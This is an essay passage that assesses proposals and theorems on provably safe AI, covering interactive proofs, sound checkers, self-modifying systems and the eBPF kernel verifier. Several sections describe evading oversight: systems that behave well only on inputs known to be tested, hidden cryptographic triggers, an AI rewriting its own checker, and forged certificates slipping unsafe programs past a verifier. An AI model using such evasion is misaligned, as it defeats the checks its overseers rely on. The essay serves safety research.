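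### Proof by random questions

Nayebi's checker has to run the AI, and Melo's has to try every input. Both tasks get harder as AI systems grow. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier queries a much more powerful prover and can detect a false claim without being able to reproduce the prover's calculations. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes that humans use such proofs to check the first AGI, which would then check its successor the same way, and so on.

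In an example Carlson borrows from a textbook, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two wallets, which look identical to her, are red and green. She holds them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks which is which. A prover who can see the colours is always right, while one who can't tell the wallets apart is guessing and is right with probability 1/2.

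A prover who is guessing has a 1/2^k chance of being right in all k rounds, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and one in a million for 20. Ordinary testing would take about 300 million trials without a failure to establish the failure rate that Yudkowsky's million rewrites require. If somebody could turn the claim into a game like the one with the wallets, 27 rounds would be enough.

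The calculation requires each round to be a fresh challenge that the prover can't predict. If there is a 1 percent chance that the prover can see the wallets in a mirror, no number of rounds brings the error below 1 percent. The rounds also show only that he can tell the wallets apart, which he might be doing by smell, and this is less than he claimed.

Carlson explains that an error of 2^−100 describes how rarely the test would go wrong. It isn't the probability that an AI is unsafe, since the AI's behaviour either meets the criterion or doesn't. Even a tiny error doesn't show whether the criterion was a good one.

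#### From wallets to ethics

Applying such tests to an AI requires expressing its safety mathematically. Carlson suggests giving every basic rule in the AI's behaviour control system its own prime number, and representing each behaviour by the product of the primes for the rules that produce it. In one example, a robot follows a tree of instructions in which "Is task ethical?" has the number 31. The path to that question has the product 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558, so a verifier can confirm that the path includes the question by checking that 558 is divisible by 31.

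This shows that the robot checks whether a task is ethical, but not that it gets the answer right. Multiplication also ignores order, so a robot that checks before doing the task has the same product as one that does the task first. Carlson notes this and correctly considers it irrelevant to the mathematical test, but order matters for safety because a robot that acts first can harm people before it checks.

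Another of Carlson's tests is meant to detect a forged ethics module by comparing it with a reference copy. It works for read-once branching programs, which are decision diagrams that test each variable at most once on any path. The verifier turns both programs into polynomials and compares their values at random points, where different programs will probably give different values. In Carlson's description, the prover calculates both values, so a dishonest prover could report the same number twice. To prevent this, the verifier would have to do the calculation itself, which is easy for programs this simple.

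Interactive proofs cannot establish the safety of programs in general. Any kind of claim that has an interactive proof is decidable, because anyone with unlimited time could work out how often the best possible prover would convince the verifier. Carlson therefore requires the control system to belong to a provably reliable class, so the AI's designers cannot use arbitrary code to control its behaviour.

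If each generation of AGI proves its successor safe, the argument extends to all generations by induction. Carlson calls this a "weak proof" because researchers have no precise definition of safety. Carlson also concedes that nobody can yet describe ethical axioms precisely, and that the methods are "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety. That seems right, because repetition can make a safety certificate almost impossible to forge but can't define safety.

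Franco and Gershenson later proved that checking whether an agent with limited memory and running time ever runs a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that can be solved with that much memory. So a powerful enough AI could in principle convince people that a limited agent never runs a dangerous program, even if they could never have worked it out themselves. The AI would still have to do the enormous calculation, and people would still have to define "dangerous".

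According to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), earlier interactive proofs with a single prover don't work for computations that consult human judgement. The paper offers new proofs that work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, or when the answers follow a simple polynomial. A verdict that depends on one person's answer to one hard question meets neither condition.

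The verifier may be unreliable too. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the general form of the wallet calculation: if a false claim has a chance q of surviving one round, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. The paper cautions that the conditions for this bound don't automatically hold when the verifier is a language model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. Rounds may not be independent, because a verifier that doesn't understand a subject may miss the same error 20 times in a row.

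### Whether a restricted system could be superintelligent

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this approach in advance, arguing that restricted classes of programs can't help to contain a superintelligence. Their definition requires a superintelligent machine to be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which rules out any system with a strict time limit. But no physical computer has unlimited memory, so taken literally the definition rules out every machine that anyone could build. The objection is more interesting if it means that a system restricted enough to verify would be too weak to matter.

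A time limit alone barely reduces what a machine can do. Claude took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a counter set to stop it after a month would have made no difference. CSER similarly pointed out that a machine might not need arbitrary subroutines to surpass people at the tasks they face. But a time limit long enough for useful work leaves far too much to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a checker that is always right has to spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore wrong that a machine with decidable safety must be weak, but they may well be right that a powerful one would be impractical to verify by exhaustive checking.

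Having to ask permission limits an AI's speed more than its intelligence. An AI could design a new drug and wait for a doctor to approve the trial. But the same rule would make an AI much worse at defending a computer network, where it might have to make thousands of decisions before anyone read the first request. The rule also gives an advantage to developers who drop it. Nayebi himself thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agents they build.

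The objection applies most strongly to Carlson's proposal. Carlson accepts that an AGI is computationally universal by definition and restricts only the system that controls its behaviour. If that system is a tree of simple rules that determines everything the AI does, the AI can't do anything its designers didn't put in the tree. But Carlson also allows the steps in the tree to be algorithms of any complexity, and one of the proposed tests treats these algorithms as black boxes. Such an AI could be arbitrarily capable, but the proof would cover only which algorithms it runs, not what they do.

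## Newer proofs aimed at weaker guarantees

The proposals all aim for less than a general safety test, so the older impossibility proofs mostly don't apply to them. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tried to prove limits on narrower guarantees, such as those for checkers that may answer "don't know", machines with finite memory, and systems that may fail one time in a billion. Some of the new theorems are correct and show what a guarantee will require of a designer. Others have mistakes in their proofs, and several come with conclusions much broader than the mathematics supports.

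*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) draws a distinction that helps in judging the newer proofs. The claim that a program is safe covers everything the program will ever do, so a single counterexample refutes it (a Π₁ claim). A program is provably safe if a proof of its safety exists, so finding one proof is enough to confirm this second claim (a Σ₁ claim). A search for a proof can therefore succeed for a particular program even though no general method decides safety.

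### A checker that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a paper they revised and retitled in 2026, study systems that may abstain when they are unsure. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof or good test results, or they may simply be mistaken.
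- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a case, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. For safety, the argument requires a checker, A, that always stops and does no harm itself. Someone then writes a program, Defy, that runs A on Defy's own code. If A outputs "harmless", Defy does harm; otherwise, Defy stops.

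1. If A called Defy harmless, Defy would do harm and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never calls Defy harmless.
2. It follows that Defy always stops without doing harm, so Defy is harmless.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow these two steps and conclude that Defy is harmless. A can't give that answer, so it fails on a case that a person can solve.

Turing used the program Contrary to prove that the perfect tester Halt can't exist. Defy limits A but doesn't rule it out, because A can stay accurate by answering "don't know".

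This version assumes that A always stops. For checkers that might run for ever or make random choices, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that reads a finished record of A's work instead of running A. Given a program P and such a record, it first checks that every step is genuine. If they all are, and the record ends with the verdict that P always stops, it runs P on the same pair of inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If a genuine record ended with the verdict that this program itself always stops, then the program, given its own code and that record, would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

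A similar trick works on decidable questions. Suppose a program calls A to determine whether the program itself will stop within a trillion steps. If A outputs "no", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. An early "no" would make the program stop in time, so an accurate A can't output "no" until the trillion steps have almost run out. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time.

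The limit remains even when some error is allowed. If A always stops and its stated probabilities may be off by up to 25 percentage points, there is a program on which A always abstains, even though the program can be proved to stop with a probability of at least 99 percent.

The theorem rules out a checker that is never wrong, that people trust, and that can settle every case people can settle. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof checker that is never wrong and that everyone can trust, since their hardware relies on it, but they don't promise that it can settle every case people can. Their hardware would not run Defy, so its owner would lose only a program that does nothing except contradict the checker.

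The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks, because a person proves that Defy is harmless by assuming that A is accurate, and A isn't allowed to assume this. Letting A assume its own accuracy leads to the Löbian obstacle. If A is inaccurate, the person's proof doesn't show that Defy is harmless. Without the assumption, anyone can prove only that Defy is harmless if A is accurate, and the theorem doesn't rule out A proving that too.

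A version of Defy could also ask a particular engineer, Anna, for approval and do harm if she gives it. Anna can't correctly approve it, but her colleagues can see that it is harmless as long as she is careful. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that people reason better than machines. They also note that a new checker could approve Defy, but somebody could then write a program that defies it.

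They write that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and still useful in practice, and that an accurate, trusted system could solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They add, more speculatively, that programs that consult the AI about themselves may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose. That seems right, since malicious software has an obvious reason to consult the scanner that is looking for it, but a checker should refuse such software anyway.

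### Finite machines of every size

Melo and colleagues hoped to avoid undecidability by building only machines that always stop. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about sentences of first-order logic and finite structures, which one can picture as tables of any finite size.

The proof describes the run of a machine as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A sentence can state that the top row is the machine's starting state, that each row follows from the one above by the machine's rules, and that the machine has stopped in some row. Some finite table satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given sentence is true in some finite table would therefore solve the halting problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also implies that no algorithm can even list all the sentences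 that are true in every finite structure.

This rules out a method that decides, for every possible requirement, whether it holds on hardware of every finite size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any one fixed, finite system.

The theorem doesn't rule out a single proof that covers every size. The earlier program added up ten numbers without reading any other memory cell. If the programmer replaces ten with n, the same three steps prove it safe for every n, which covers infinitely many machines. But no method will find such a proof every time one is needed.

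The theorem also doesn't conflict with how Melo's team proposed to build AI. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of their paper on halting machines, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe an "enumerable set" of aligned systems assembled from operations that engineers have proved aligned. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a list of everything true in all finite structures, but their list can leave out many aligned systems as long as every system on it is aligned. They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. That is false when alignment must hold for inputs of every size, as the program Delay showed and Trakhtenbrot's theorem also shows.

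Gumbau Mezquita then shows that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, which the paper calls a trilemma. Even for one finite system, the worst cases may take far too long to check. The paper's example is chess. Perfect play is decidable in principle, but no computer could find it by going through all of the game's positions, which number about 10^44.

That limits anyone who needs an exact answer to every question. But a designer who can choose the question can pick one that is easier to prove. For example, it takes a moment to prove that a bishop starting on a light square never reaches a dark one, and the proof covers all 10^44 chess positions. The proposals that rely on sound checkers have already given up completeness, so the trilemma places no new limit on them.

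### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's stronger argument is that a system able to rewrite itself won't stay the one that somebody checked. (Pérez-Acle cites a later version of the paper as *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.) The paper represents self-modification by a rule, Φ, that turns each program into its successor. The theorem states that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged. It makes two main assumptions about Φ:

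- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, stability. A program is stable if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. By the first assumption, stability depends only on what a program computes. The second assumption guarantees that some program is unstable, and a further technical condition guarantees that some program is stable. Stability is therefore a non-trivial property of what programs compute, so it is undecidable.

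The second assumption is the one that matters for the proposals, because it describes a rewriting rule that nobody should want. Suppose Φ replaces a program only when a sound checker has accepted a proof that the successor is safe, and otherwise leaves the program alone. This rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. (The first assumption is also doubtful for an AI that edits its own code, since two programs can compute the same function with very different code.)

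Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate, and therefore that only narrow AI can. This doesn't follow. If the nth version of a program prints the first n digits of π, every version computes something new, but it is easy to prove that none of them will ever print a letter. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that the results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that what a particular system will do is an empirical question.

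#### What "faithful" means

The paper's broadest claim is that an unsafe system can evade every "faithful" verification scheme. A scheme, as defined here, checks a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage and bases its verdict only on those results. It is faithful if it approves every system whose observed behaviour is entirely correct.

The proof relies on the scheme's choice of inputs being known in advance. One can therefore write a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others, and the scheme will approve it. If the scheme checks different inputs at the next stage, the system's next version behaves well on those instead, so the system passes at every stage despite being unsafe.

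This proof is correct, and it refutes the view that passing a fixed, finite set of tests proves a system safe on every input. It assumes the tests are known beforehand, so it doesn't cover an inspector who picks inputs at random after the system is finished, though such an inspector can still miss rare failures. None of the main proposals bases its guarantee on fixed tests.

A scheme that demands proofs isn't faithful in this sense, because it rejects a system that has passed every test but has no proof. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses unfaithful schemes, arguing that they either approve nothing or reject a safe system. But a system that behaves well on the observed inputs may misbehave on others, in which case rejecting it is right. Gumbau Mezquita also asserts that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour. That is true of a verifier that only runs the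 system, but one that reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs with a single proof.

#### A proof before each change

These theorems therefore don't rule out requiring a proof before each change, which is what Yudkowsky wanted. If the first version is safe and a sound checker has accepted a proof for every replacement, every version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version of this idea in which the system halts after each change until a verifier has approved the new version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the pause prevents a new version from acting before anyone has checked it, but maintains that the undecidability remains, because nothing guarantees in general that the new check will be correct. If the checker is sound, the missing guarantee is that somebody will find a proof, and when nobody does, the old version keeps running.

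With this method, the AI may run out of provable improvements, and it has to wait while it looks for proofs, which could matter a great deal in a competitive market. The AI must also be unable to change the checker or the requirement, since an AI that can rewrite the checker can approve anything. And if the AI tries to approve a successor on general grounds, without a specific proof, it meets the Löbian obstacle.

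Gumbau Mezquita also considers having one AGI supervise another, and argues that an adequate supervisor would itself have to be an AGI and would need its own supervisor, without end. This is a fair warning about plans in which one AI simply judges another, such as debates between AI systems in front of a judge, though such plans don't usually promise a certificate. The argument doesn't apply when the supervised system has to supply evidence that a less capable supervisor can check. The colour-blind verifier with the two wallets catches a prover who sees more than she does, and a proof checker a few hundred lines long can reject a bad proof from an AGI.

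### Complicated cases

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) looks at single decisions instead of whole programs. A case, x, records what an AI system observed, what it did and the policy it had to follow. P(x) means that the decision complied with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the full list.

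Hasan proves that a sound formal theory can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. Legg used nearly the same argument about predictors. If the theory proved such a statement, a short program could search through its proofs, find the statement and print x, so x would have a description shorter than n bits, contradicting K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. But the theorem is about the combined statement that P(x) and K(x) > n, and the part that can't be proved is K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal theory can't prove K(x) > n for any x when n is large enough. That doesn't settle whether the theory can prove P(x) alone.

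Suppose a policy forbids a car to exceed 30 miles an hour, and a case consists of a gigabyte of noisy camera data and the decision to drive at 20. The noise makes the case extremely complex, but anyone can prove that the decision complied by comparing 20 with 30. Hasan assumes only that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all possible cases of that length comply with the policy. The policy "the first digit is 0" meets that assumption, since half of all strings of zeros and ones comply, and a basic theory of arithmetic can certify every string that does.

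Designers are therefore unaffected if they pick simple cases, or complicated cases with a policy that is easy to check. Verifiers must miss some compliant cases when compliance is undecidable, such as when the policy forbids approving programs that do harm. This limit comes from the difficulty of the policy, and the older theorems already imply it.

No proposal promises what the theorem rules out, because nobody needs a proof that a case is complicated. Hasan recommends the method that Tegmark and Omohundro favour, in which each decision comes with its own proof. This is good advice, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion. Hasan defines a case as certifiable when there is a proof that the verifier accepts, so a case that can't be certified has no such proof to attach. Attaching proofs saves the verifier from searching for them but doesn't let it certify any more cases.

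### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim of the new papers, that the very concept of safety-critical AI "is a logical impossibility." It offers five mathematical arguments, which it calls "pillars." In the two most relevant to the proposals, Yao argues that checking an AI's safety is computationally intractable and that safe AI systems are so rare that nobody could find one.

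#### The cost of checking

Yao proves that verifying safety is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short counterexample that a computer can check quickly. The coNP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm solves all of them.

The proof starts with a logical formula containing m yes-or-no variables. From it, Yao constructs an AI policy, a rule for choosing actions, that acts safely when its input makes the formula true and unsafely when its input makes the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. Deciding whether a formula is true for all inputs is coNP-complete, so deciding whether an AI policy is perfectly safe is at least as hard.

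This rules out a fast checker that gives the exact answer for every policy, which no proposal promises. It doesn't make exact checking logically impossible, because every coNP-complete problem is decidable. Engineers also routinely solve large instances of some coNP-complete problems. For example, chip makers check that two circuits always give the same output, which is feasible because their circuits are far from the worst case.

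A designer can also choose a policy that is easy to check. Suppose a neural network proposes a dose for an insulin pump, and the pump delivers either that dose or 10 units, whichever is smaller. One line of reasoning proves that no dose exceeds 10 units, however complicated the network is. (Whether 10 units is safe for the patient is a question about the specification.)

Yao says that the result also covers systems that may occasionally fail, but the proof covers only failure tolerances below 1/2^m, where 2^m is the number of possible inputs. That limit shrinks as the system becomes more complex, so a tolerance of one failure in a billion falls outside the proof for any sufficiently complex system, although Yao places it within the intractable region. The proof covers that tolerance only when m is at most 29. A system with m = 29 has about 537 million inputs, which a computer checking a billion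 a second would get through in about half a second.

The proof doesn't reach that tolerance for larger systems. Showing with 95 percent confidence that such a system meets it would take about three billion random tests without a failure.

Yao answers that good average performance is not very reassuring, because a capable AI with bad aims would search for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail. This strong argument is why Tegmark and Omohundro don't rely on tests. It supports designing systems so that they can be proved safe, and it doesn't show that such systems can't exist.

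Another theorem concerns hidden triggers. Yao describes a policy that becomes catastrophic when a secret cryptographic function of the input outputs a string beginning with 1, and claims that finding the danger would take exponentially large computations. But by Yao's own account, the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts. A rarer trigger, such as a 128-bit password, could stay hidden from testing, but a checker that requires a proof of safety would reject that policy without finding the password.

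#### The rarity of safe systems

Yao's other main claim is that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line has no area, so parameters chosen at random would have no chance of being safe.

A very small network shows that this is false in general. Suppose it has one adjustable number, w, and sets the dose at w times a reading x between 0 and 1. If only doses above 10 units are unsafe, every value of w from 0 to 10 is safe, and that interval has length 10.

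The mistake in the proof concerns the safety margin, the distance between a network's inputs and the nearest point at which it would become unsafe. Yao assumes that this margin changes continuously with the parameters, then claims that an arbitrarily small change can always push it below the required level. That can happen only if the margin is already exactly at that level. If w is 5, the largest dose is 5 units, and raising w by 0.01 raises it to only 5.01. Contrary to Yao's claim, continuity implies that if a network's margin exceeds the required level, all networks with close enough parameters are also safe, and together they take up a positive volume.

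Yao's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Yao randomly drew 50,000 simple linear policies, and 186 of them (0.372 percent, or about one in 270) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1 percent. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if safe policies formed a set of measure zero, random draws should never find one.

The paper also tries to extend its results from perfect safety to any tolerance for error. This step assumes that every system that meets a loose standard also meets a strict one, when the reverse is true. Yao wrote that a formal verification of the core theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language, was in progress, but Lean would have rejected this step.

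#### Choosing a system

If safe systems were as rare as Yao thinks, that would matter a great deal to someone picking systems at random, but much less to someone designing one. Yao calculates that if only one function of ten yes-or-no inputs is safe, it is one of about 10^308. The function that tells odd numbers from even ones is equally rare among functions of ten binary digits, yet a beginner can write it in one line of code.

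Training a neural network falls somewhere between random choice and design. Yao argues that training would almost never reach a sufficiently thin set of safe settings. The argument assumes that the set is thin and that typical training paths avoid thin sets, so the conclusion nearly follows from the assumptions. Engineers can also aim for a thin set directly. A random draw has no chance of making a parameter exactly zero, but engineers often set parameters to zero to make a network smaller. Still, nobody knows how to aim for safe settings this way when they can't define "safe", and that is a much more serious problem than the thinness of the set.

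The claim that safety-critical AI is impossible rests on a separate argument, not on either pillar. Safety engineering requires a list of every way a system can fail, and people use machine learning precisely where they can't write such a list. Yao concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. The weak point is the demand for a complete list. The pump's designers don't need to know all the ways its network can go wrong, because the limit of 10 units covers every one of them. Such a limit works only for harms that somebody can describe in terms of the system's outputs, so Yao's argument has more force against a promise such as "never manipulates anyone".

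Yao also lists three options for the future, one of which is to limit the capability of AI systems so that verification remains feasible. That option would be pointless if safety-critical AI were a contradiction in terms, and Yao describes the paper's barriers as "not a declaration of impossibility".

### Which proposals the results affect

Some of these results don't apply to the proposals, some show that a guarantee reduces a system's capability, and one refutes a claim made in a proposal.

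| Result | What it rules out | Effect on the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbau Mezquita on rewriting | Predicting, for every program, whether a rule that can spoil safe programs will do so | Misses them |
| Gumbau Mezquita on faithful schemes | Proving safety with a fixed, finite set of tests | Misses them |
| Hasan | Proving that a case is both compliant and highly complex | Misses them |
| Yao on rarity | Nothing, because the proof fails | Misses them |
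| Panigrahy and Sharan | A trusted checker that is never wrong and matches people on every case | Costs capability |
| Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma | A verifier that is sound, complete and fast | Costs capability |
| Yao on checking | A fast, exact check of every policy | Costs capability |
| Gumbau Mezquita on finite machines | Deciding every requirement for machines of every finite size | Defeats a claim by Melo and colleagues |

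The method of assembling systems from proven parts doesn't depend on the last row's claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. The results would also rule out a guarantee to approve every safe program or every safe improvement, but none of the main proposals includes one.

These theorems establish that a sound checker will reject some safe programs, but not how much this reduces capability. Rejecting Defy, the clearest example, would lose nothing useful.

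## What a sound checker can still promise

A sound checker can't approve every safe program, but it can approve every program its owner needs if some checkable rule covers all of those programs and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle proves this and works out what such a checker requires. In the paper, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. "Safe" means the program never performs one specified forbidden operation, so the results concern a formal property and not harm itself.

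### Watching for violations

A certificate that a program is unsafe can be a single number, the step at which the program performs the forbidden operation. Anyone can check it by running the program to that step. Every unsafe program has such a certificate, and a gatekeeper who keeps watching will eventually find it.

Although watching a program run can confirm any violation of "never do X", no checker can confirm every case of compliance. Suppose a checker accepted some certificate of safety for every safe program and none for any unsafe one. Given HaltHarm and an inner program T, a gatekeeper could alternate between running HaltHarm for one more step and testing one more possible certificate. Eventually either HaltHarm would do harm, showing that T stops, or a certificate would pass, showing that T never stops. That would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

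Many safe programs still have certificates, like the one that adds up ten memory cells. But there are even very short programs that nobody knows how to certify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Mathematicians have checked up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one, but when Pérez-Acle wrote, in November 2026, nobody had proved the conjecture, so nobody could certify the program.

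For some other requirements, a checker cannot always confirm even a violation. Suppose a program must publish the same report whatever the value of a secret bit. It could publish "0" at once if the bit is 0, but run T before publishing "0" if the bit is 1. The reports differ exactly when T runs forever, and waiting for any finite time cannot show that the report for bit 1 will never arrive. The requirement that every request eventually gets an answer has the same problem, because a missing answer may only be late.

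Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover every program that meets a requirement only if each such program meets it by visibly doing something that no later action can undo. One such requirement is "On the test input, send the auditor a signed statement before doing anything else." A program that never does anything violates this requirement, even though it is harmless. Such a requirement also has to name particular inputs, because no finite record can cover infinitely many.

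### What the checker has to admit

A gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the programs that the gatekeeper has to admit, and A the programs that the checker does admit. The gatekeeper needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A includes everything in O and nothing unsafe. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states when this is possible:

- A checker that always reaches a verdict can do it exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P.
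- A checker that may keep a program waiting for ever can do it exactly when some set A between O and P is confirmable, meaning that a procedure eventually accepts every member of A and never accepts anything else.

The proof has two directions. If a suitable checker exists, the programs it admits form a set between O and P, and running the checker decides or confirms membership in that set. Conversely, if a suitable set A has a procedure for recognising its members, that procedure can serve as the checker.

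If the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, then O equals P, so A must also equal P, which the asymmetry theorem rules out. The impossibility therefore comes from requiring too much in O. A gatekeeper that has to admit only some safe programs can still guarantee that nothing unsafe gets in.

Requiring the gatekeeper to admit slightly fewer safe programs may not be enough. Suppose users label each program "mandatory" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program labelled "mandatory" but may reject safe programs labelled "optional". No sound checker can do this either, because a user can put the "mandatory" label on any program. The programs in O need some recognisable feature that guarantees safety. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is the set of programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it.

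The theorem nearly restates the problem, and the paper credits earlier work on security policies for the case where O equals P. But it replaces a question that has a discouraging answer when asked about all programs. The new question is whether a checkable rule covers the programs people want, and engineers can investigate that for particular kinds of program.

### A checker in the Linux kernel

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the verifier for eBPF, a system that lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) explain in *Keel* that when a user loads a program, the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and stops on every input.

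The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes two steps. The verifier first rejects programs that contain loops (Cai and colleagues say only that control flow must be bounded). It then follows every path through the program and records what sort of value each register could hold. For example, if a program adds two memory addresses, the verifier marks the result as an ordinary number and rejects the program if it later uses the result as an address.

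Here P contains every program that is safe to run in the kernel, and A contains the programs the verifier passes. O consists roughly of the networking and monitoring programs that people want to load.

Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program outside A. It writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first piece takes up u bytes, where u is at most 800. The second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier keeps only a separate range for each number. It records that the second piece's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800, and adds the upper limits to get 1,600. Since that is beyond the end of the buffer, it rejects the program.

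Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from programmers' questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. In 191 of them, the program had a bug. In the other 44, or 19 percent, the source code was correct, and the fix was to change the compiler or its settings (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). This suggests that most rejections are due to bugs in the program, and that the verifier's own limits account for a minority of the rest. It doesn't show what share of all useful programs the verifier rejects, since programmers may rewrite a program instead of reporting the problem.

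A sound checker can also improve by recognising more safe programs. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a set of patches proposed to the kernel's developers, added a form of proof-carrying code. When the verifier can't establish that a step is safe, it sends the exact condition to a solver outside the kernel, which looks for a proof. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. With this addition, 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected could pass under the same definition of a safe program.

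That is true only if the proof checker is sound, and this one wasn't. When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise it, they found 13 bugs. The checker accepted some proof steps without examining them, and the researchers showed that an attacker could forge a certificate to get an unsafe program past the kernel's checks.

Keel, a replacement for the old checker, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the certificate establishes the required condition. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted everything the old checker did, plus 16 valid certificates the old one had rejected, and it also rejected the forgeries. The guarantee still depends on the verifier that produces the condition and on the compiler that translates Keel's code. *BeePL* (2025) reports that the verifier has both accepted unsafe programs and rejected safe ones, and that nobody has written a formal specification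 of what makes an eBPF program safe.

"Sound" describes what a checker is supposed to be, and someone has to establish that its code is sound. This is a good reason to keep proof checkers short.

### Safe programs that every checker misses

For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that the checker never approves. If the checker is n bits long, the program is only slightly longer. The program, q, contains a copy of the checker and can read its own text. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can be written to do this.

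1. q goes through all possible certificates in order and runs the checker on each one.
2. If the checker accepts a certificate that q is safe, q performs the forbidden operation.
3. In that case the checker would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker never does this, so no certificate for q ever passes.
4. q therefore keeps searching for ever and never performs the forbidden operation. It is safe, and the checker never approves it.

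Besides the checker, q needs only a search loop and a way to obtain its own text. The length of those parts doesn't depend on the checker. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. The extra parts took 938 to 949 characters, and none of the four programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

A new checker could approve q but would miss another safe program built the same way, as with Defy, the program that contradicts a trusted checker. A finite number of additions can't fix this, because every sound checker misses infinitely many safe programs. But q is as useless as Defy, so the construction doesn't show that a checker has to miss any program its owner wants.

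To see what simple rules miss, Pérez-Acle classified every machine of a certain type with three to five states. The rule "admit a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it" admitted no unsafe machines. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. Most of the loss occurs because the rule is crude, since an exact method exists for machines this small. A combination of better sound methods, applied to all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, classified 98.2 percent as safe or unsafe, with no errors.

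### The cost of a time limit

A time limit of T steps makes it decidable whether a program performs the forbidden operation, because anyone can run the program for T steps and see. A faster checker would have to work out the answer from the code.

No checker that is always right can finish well before the limit of T steps on every program. If D is such a checker, one can write a version of Defy that runs D on its own text with the limit T and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D finished well before the limit, the program would have time to do this, and D would be wrong whatever it predicted. D must therefore take about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor.

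The program that forces this running time is short, because a large limit takes few bits to write down (40 for a trillion). Running a program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation also takes about T steps, so a checker that is much faster than the sandbox on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. The kernel's verifier declines when it reaches its limit, which is one million instructions according to a log in Sun's proposal.

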